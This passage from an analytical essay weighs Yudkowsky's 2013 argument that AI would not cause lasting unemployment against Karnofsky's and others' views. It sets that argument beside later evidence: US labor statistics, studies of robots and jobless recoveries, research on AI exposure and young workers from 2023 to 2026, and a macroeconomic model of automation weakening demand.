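Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence would not simply make money for its owners. He imagined one that would build its own molecular factories and have no need to sell anything. If companies or governments instead kept control of very capable AI and used it to run businesses, people who owned no shares could still end up jobless and poor, as the questioner feared.

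### The assumption about speed

The forecast therefore depends on AI improving itself faster than businesses adopt it. Yudkowsky argued that new technology takes time to spread through an economy, but that this delay would not slow down an AI rewriting its own code. Suppose businesses need 15 years to replace most workers once AI can do most jobs. If AI then takes two years to far surpass human ability, most people will still have jobs by then. If it takes 30 years, mass unemployment will begin after 15 years and last for the remaining 15.

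One commenter expected AI to spend decades at an IQ between 60 and 100, arguing that an AI with an IQ of 70 would be little better at improving AI than a person with the same IQ. Others replied that such an AI could run much faster than a person, or might be unusually good at improving code. One guessed that researchers could get from IQ 60 to IQ 180 in about six months, since Einstein's brain was not built very differently from a below-average one. The first commenter conceded that IQ is a very crude measure for AI, whose mix of abilities is unlikely to match a human's.

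Another commenter pointed out that much of science consists of waiting for data. An experiment on the evolution of *E. coli* took from 1988 to 2010 to reach 50,000 generations, and physicists needed three years to collect enough events to confirm the top quark. These delays would slow an AI that needed new experiments or hardware, but not one that could improve greatly just by rewriting its software.

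Mass unemployment also might not require AI that can do most jobs. One commenter thought that narrow software and robots could do a large part of today's routine work, and that long-term unemployment of 20 to 30 percent would be unsustainable. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's forecast, because narrow systems could displace many people without ever being able to improve themselves. He would have answered that those people should find other jobs, so the disagreement is again about re-employment.

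### Karnofsky's comparison

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion without relying on slow adoption. In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, he argues that people underestimate how capable AI must be to cause lasting unemployment. If AI replaced more than 3 million American truck drivers, he says, they would get other jobs. To keep them out of work, AI would have to outperform them at essentially everything with economic value, including caring for people, intricate manual work, interviewing neighbors, and perhaps working on small farms that customers like because people run them.

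Karnofsky compares this with AI that could do everything today's successful scientists and engineers do. He thinks such AI could cause explosive growth or even human extinction, and he sees "a solid chance" that it would come first, because research might not require human-level dexterity or social skills. The world could then change completely while everyone still had some skill worth paying for.

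Karnofsky's argument is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's because it claims less. It requires only that AI might learn research before it learns the full range of low-skilled work, whereas Yudkowsky's requires an intelligence explosion too fast for businesses to keep up with. Karnofsky grants that AI could learn them in the opposite order. But he sets a high threshold for unemployment. As Gwern had argued, employers may turn down someone who can do useful work if training and supervision cost more than the work is worth.

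In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts treats the two risks as basically one issue and thinks that in likely scenarios they happen together. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had expected an AI catastrophe instead of mass unemployment.

### What would have proved him wrong

One commenter on the Anti-FAQ imagined a world in which machines could do all work but people still paid human barbers, bartenders and booksellers because they enjoyed the experience. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky since the reply mentions "the view I criticized", answered that if sentiment were the only remaining reason to employ anyone, unemployment would very plausibly be massively higher, and only a few owners of capital could afford all those hairdressers. The writer added that if things ended up that way, "I would call my thesis falsified".

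This test is clear but extreme, and it concerns the distant future more than the causes of unemployment in 2013. A world with 25 percent unemployment and plenty of useful work left undone would not meet it, so Yudkowsky could still blame obstacles to hiring.

### The 2017 primer

In his unfinished Arbital primer for AI researchers, Yudkowsky still emphasized demand and obstacles to hiring. He wanted readers to find lasting unemployment surprising. Nobody could yet build a robot that reliably emptied a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, so he thought it strange to suppose that some people could do nothing anyone would pay for. He also asked why those people couldn't work for each other if nobody else would hire them.

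He offered answers from several political perspectives. Minimum wages, payroll taxes and licensing might make people too expensive to hire. The rich might be running out of things to want, while the people who want things have no money. Followers of the economist Henry George would say that unemployed people can't build houses or grow food for each other because they own no land. In a depression, there might also be too little spending to keep people employed. Yudkowsky noted that the same people had jobs again a decade after the Great Depression.

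Yudkowsky later conceded more than he had in 2013. He wrote that AI, and ordinary programming much more so, could have devalued many jobs that don't need a college degree. He also thought it "possible and maybe probable" that, all else equal, AI that mastered more perceptual and motor tasks would leave more people permanently unemployed. In 2013 he had called a similar outcome plausible but not what he mainly expected.

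This concession is consistent with his earlier position, because he still suspected that obstacles in the modern world were stopping people from contributing, and removing those obstacles could change the outcome. He advised taxing and regulating the transactions of struggling workers as little as possible, and mentioned wage subsidies as an alternative to the minimum wage. The concession is about AI taking over more tasks, not about AI improving itself, so it doesn't affect his argument about an intelligence explosion.

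### AI in 2026

By late 2026, AI could do expert-level work in programming and mathematics, and developers were using it to help build its successors. So far, progress has been more gradual than Yudkowsky predicted. He did not expect human programmers to improve broad AI gradually through the range of human ability, but developers have released a series of general-purpose models, which businesses have adopted along the way. AI's early strength in technical work fits Karnofsky's argument better. AI could still begin improving itself faster than businesses can adopt it, so Yudkowsky's long-term "No" remains untested.

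Yudkowsky's assumption that AI would be adopted slowly looks less safe than it did. Tawil's 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that some researchers expect AI systems to work as "drop-in remote workers". A company could presumably give such a system the same accounts and software as a new employee, which is much quicker than replacing a fleet of trucks. That would leave more time for mass unemployment before any intelligence explosion. Tawil attributes the sharp disagreement among forecasters partly to uncertainty about how fast AI will improve, how fast it will spread and how well it can substitute for people. The paper also reports that by 2018, occupations that had appeared since 1940 accounted for 60 percent of jobs, which supports Yudkowsky's faith in re-employment.

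Economists remain divided. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, described in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. A month later, in July 2026, Platformer reported that more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates had signed a warning about AI and jobs. Yet most of the seven experts on Platformer's podcast series doubted that mass long-term unemployment was coming, though they thought AI would probably change most jobs dramatically.

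## What do later employment data show?

The high unemployment that Yudkowsky was trying to explain disappeared over the next six years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these annual averages for the United States:

| Year | Unemployment rate | Share of people aged 25–54 with a job |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4.6% | 79.9% |
| 2010 | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| 2013 | 7.4% | 75.9% |
| 2016 | 4.9% | 77.9% |
| 2019 | 3.7% | 80.0% |

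Unemployment also falls when people give up looking for work, as many had by 2013, so the last column shows, as a check, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who had a job. Most people that age are too old for college and too young to retire. The share with a job rose by about 4 percentage points between 2013 and 2019. Long-term unemployment fell too, from 4.3 million people in June 2013 to about 1.2 million in December 2019.

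This is strong evidence that machines had not permanently removed the need for these workers. Machines kept improving during those years, and employers hired anyway. This hiring is also hard to reconcile with the theory that millions of unemployed people could add nothing to an employer's output. Smaller lasting losses remain possible, since the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs was still lower in 2019 than in 2000, when it was 81.5 percent.

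It is much harder to tell from the recovery which of Yudkowsky's explanations was right. The Federal Reserve never adopted NGDP level targeting, and NGDP grew by about 4 percent a year without returning to its old path. The country also carried out no general reform of licensing or hiring law. Jobs came back without either remedy, which suggests that re-employment was still working, but slowly. Slow wage growth probably helped. If spending grows 4 percent a year and wages grow 2 percent, employers can pay for about 2 percent more workers each year, more than enough for a workforce growing by 1 percent.

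Unemployment fell much faster after the pandemic recession than after the 2008 recession, from 14.8 percent in April 2020 to 3.9 percent by December 2021. Governments spent heavily, and NGDP returned to its earlier path within about two years, much as Yudkowsky had wanted after 2008, though inflation also reached 7 percent. But most people who lost jobs in April 2020 were on temporary layoff and expected to go back, so re-employing them was easier.

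### Routine jobs and recessions

Automation could still have slowed the recovery from the Great Recession without preventing it. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) looked at routine occupations, such as clerical and assembly work, in which people mostly follow set procedures. These jobs had been shrinking as a share of US employment for 35 years. The paper found that essentially all of the losses happened during economic downturns, and that the failure of routine jobs to return could account for the jobless recoveries as a whole.

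Suppose an economy has 40 routine jobs and 60 non-routine jobs, and a recession eliminates 4 routine jobs and 3 non-routine ones. If only the 3 non-routine jobs come back, employment stalls at 96 instead of returning to 100, even if machines now do the work of the 4 lost routine jobs and output has fully recovered.

This is evidence for Gwern's suggestion that gradual automation can cause sudden job losses in a recession, but it doesn't explain why the people who lost their jobs took so long to find different work, which was Yudkowsky's question.

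If technology caused the jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too, because they were also losing routine jobs. Graetz and Michaels tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2016), using data on 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. They compared recoveries before and after 1985, and compared 28 industries by how much routine work each involved.

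The jobless recoveries seen in the United States since 1990 were not typical of the 17 countries. Across all of them, GDP recovered more slowly after 1985, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Industries with a lot of routine work had deeper recessions than others, but this was already true before 1985 and did not get worse. Industries where robots could do more of the work didn't have worse recoveries either. The one partial exception was industries with a lot of computer and communications equipment, which added jobs more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries.

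Graetz and Michaels's results for the United States alone agreed with Jaimovich and Siu's. So technology may have contributed to jobless recoveries there, but something else must explain why the same technology did not have that effect elsewhere. According to a summary from the labor research institute IZA, Graetz and Michaels suggested that either American firms adopted technology differently or American policies and institutions were responsible. The second explanation is close to Yudkowsky's view, but he worried that employers found it too hard to fire people, while Graetz and Michaels suggested that weaker unions had made workers easier to replace. Their data end in 2011, so they include only the beginning of the recovery Yudkowsky was writing about.

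### Robots in the United States and Germany

Studies of industrial robots are more direct, because economists can count the machines. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some areas specialized in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as car making. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from how quickly the same industries had adopted them in Europe, to avoid blaming robots for problems that those industries had only in the United States.

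Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs in an exposed area by about 0.4 percentage points relative to other areas. Robots also make goods cheaper for people in other areas. After allowing for this, they estimated that the same increase in robots reduced the national share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

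These losses are real but far too small to explain the fall in employment during the Great Recession. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which lowered the share of American adults with a job by about 0.2 percentage points. Between 2007 and 2010, that share fell by about 4.5 points.

Germany used more robots and had a better result. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used German employment records from 1994 to 2014. Areas with more robots lost manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs fully offset the losses. Many factory workers stayed with their employers and took on new tasks. The losses fell mainly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing when they started work.

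This supports Yudkowsky's remark that Germany's use of robots was hard to reconcile with the theory that robots were causing unemployment. It is much better evidence than his comparison of national unemployment rates, but it still doesn't show that labor-market reforms made the difference.

Both studies compare places, so neither directly measures national unemployment. If one town loses 2 jobs to robots and a neighboring town gains 2 as people move, the gap between them changes by 4 jobs, but the country has lost none. Comparisons between occupations, which make up most of the evidence about AI, have the same problem.

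### Slower hiring since 2023

US unemployment has risen gradually from 3.4 percent in April 2023 and was above 4 percent in 2025. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) attribute almost all of the recent rise to people leaving unemployment more slowly.

Unemployment can rise without any extra layoffs if unemployed people find jobs more slowly. If a share *s* of employed people become unemployed each month, and a share *f* of unemployed people find jobs, the unemployment rate settles at *s*/(*s* + *f*). With *s* at 1.5 percent and *f* at 30 percent, the rate is 4.8 percent. If *f* drops to 25 percent, the rate rises to 5.7 percent. Raising *s* to 1.8 percent, with *f* still at 30 percent, would have the same effect.

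AI seems to have some connection with the slowdown. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed study published in November, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in occupations whose tasks AI is better able to do, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing or leaving their jobs faster than before.

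That sounds like what Yudkowsky described in 2013, but AI could easily cause it too. A company that starts using AI for customer service may stop replacing people who leave instead of firing anyone. Separations then stay the same, while people who would have applied for those openings have to search longer.

Weak spending or fear of lawsuits should slow hiring in most occupations, whereas AI should slow it most in occupations whose work it can do. Kaymak's finding is therefore evidence that AI has played some role. It isn't conclusive, because occupations exposed to AI, such as programming, may also have suffered more from higher interest rates or from overhiring during the pandemic.

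Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, grouped people by their occupation's exposure to AI and by how steadily they usually worked, then estimated how much each group contributed to the slowdown between July 2023 and March 2026. Steady workers in exposed occupations had the biggest decline. They had fallen behind other steady workers in this way only once before, in the early 2000s, when personal computers were spreading. But they make up a small share of the unemployed. Exposed workers accounted for at most about a third of the slowdown, and less exposed workers for about half.

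The exposure scores come from a 2020 paper that predates ChatGPT, so they may put some occupations in the wrong group. If the split is roughly right, most of the slowdown has a cause that affects people whose work AI can't do. Whatever its cause, the slowdown has had lasting effects for some people. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, but in most age and education groups, long-term unemployment makes up a larger share of total unemployment than it did before the pandemic.

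### Young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, who had blamed technology for weak employment in 2013. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. They found no widespread job losses from AI. Total employment at the firms they studied rose by about 6 percent after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent.

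Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, which is the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. This figure compares the two groups and is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, and employment of young people as a whole fell by only about 2 percent.

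Like Yudkowsky, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued from timing. They objected to an earlier version of the study because job openings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. If companies had already cut back on hiring, employment would fall later anyway as people left and weren't replaced. Young workers would be affected first, because their numbers depend most on new hiring.

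This explains the start of the decline better than its length. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has been flat or rising in those where AI mostly complements workers. But the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

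Other researchers disagree about whether the problem appears in unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. It found no significant increase in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. An earlier Dallas Fed analysis suggests one reason unemployment might miss the problem. It found that employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer were moving straight into work from outside the labor force, for example from college. People who stay in school or stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. But the analysis did not find that low job-finding rates among the unemployed were the main cause, which is hard to reconcile with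 Kaymak's results.

In November 2026, Federal Reserve staff published a review of the wider evidence, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), based mostly on analysis done by June. They described AI's effects on labor so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They saw some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but thought most of the transition was still ahead because most firms used AI lightly or not at all. That seems fair, since there is fairly good evidence that AI is reducing some entry-level hiring but only weak evidence that it has raised national unemployment by much.

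### When automation weakens demand

These comparisons mostly treat a slowdown that affects everyone as separate from AI. In 2013, Yudkowsky similarly separated automation from weak spending. But in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) built a model in which automation causes weak spending.

In the model, machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. Better AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do. The economy could then produce more, but a larger share of its income goes to the machines' owners. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners save some of their income, and save a larger share as they get richer.

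Suppose output is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. Workers spend all they earn, and the other 40 of spending comes from owners' consumption and business investment. Automation then cuts workers' share of income from 60 to 57 percent, as in Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) unchanged, owners' consumption and investment still total 40. Workers spend 3 less, so businesses sell 3 less and pay out 3 less in income. Workers bear 57 percent of that loss, so they spend another 1.7 less, and so on.

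Output eventually settles at 93. Workers earn and spend 53, and the other 40 of spending is unchanged. Owners still receive 40 because they have a larger share of a smaller economy. Each business had a good reason to automate, but none considered that its workers were other businesses' customers.

With full employment, the same automation would eventually raise output to about 110, and workers would earn about 63, more than they did at the start. This requires owners' consumption and investment to rise from 40 to about 47. A central bank can achieve that by setting the right interest rates, but Fornaro and Wolf describe two obstacles.

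One obstacle is inflation. At first, automation reduces the demand for labor more than it raises productivity, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages have to fall through rising prices. If the central bank refuses to allow any extra inflation, the result is unemployment. The other obstacle arises once firms have built the machines and investment slows down. Keeping people employed may then require an interest rate below zero, which the model's central bank can't set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor, which makes workers cheaper to hire and gives them more to spend. Yudkowsky had also mentioned wage subsidies in his 2017 primer.

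Fornaro and Wolf don't predict that this slump will happen. They leave out the possibility that AI speeds up science, for example, which could encourage people to spend and invest more. Their model also describes 2013 poorly, because its slump comes with rapid productivity growth, and productivity growth was slow then. Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of that improvement began before generative AI. AI has already raised US inflation, though through the cost of memory chips and software rather than the labor market.

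The model makes it harder to treat automation and weak demand as rival explanations. Even if Yudkowsky had shown that more spending would put people back to work, machines could still have contributed to their unemployment. The model also makes it harder to interpret the estimate that exposed workers account for at most a third of the recent slowdown. If office workers earn less because of AI and stop eating out, a waiter who can't find work is counted in the less exposed group, even though AI is part of the reason.
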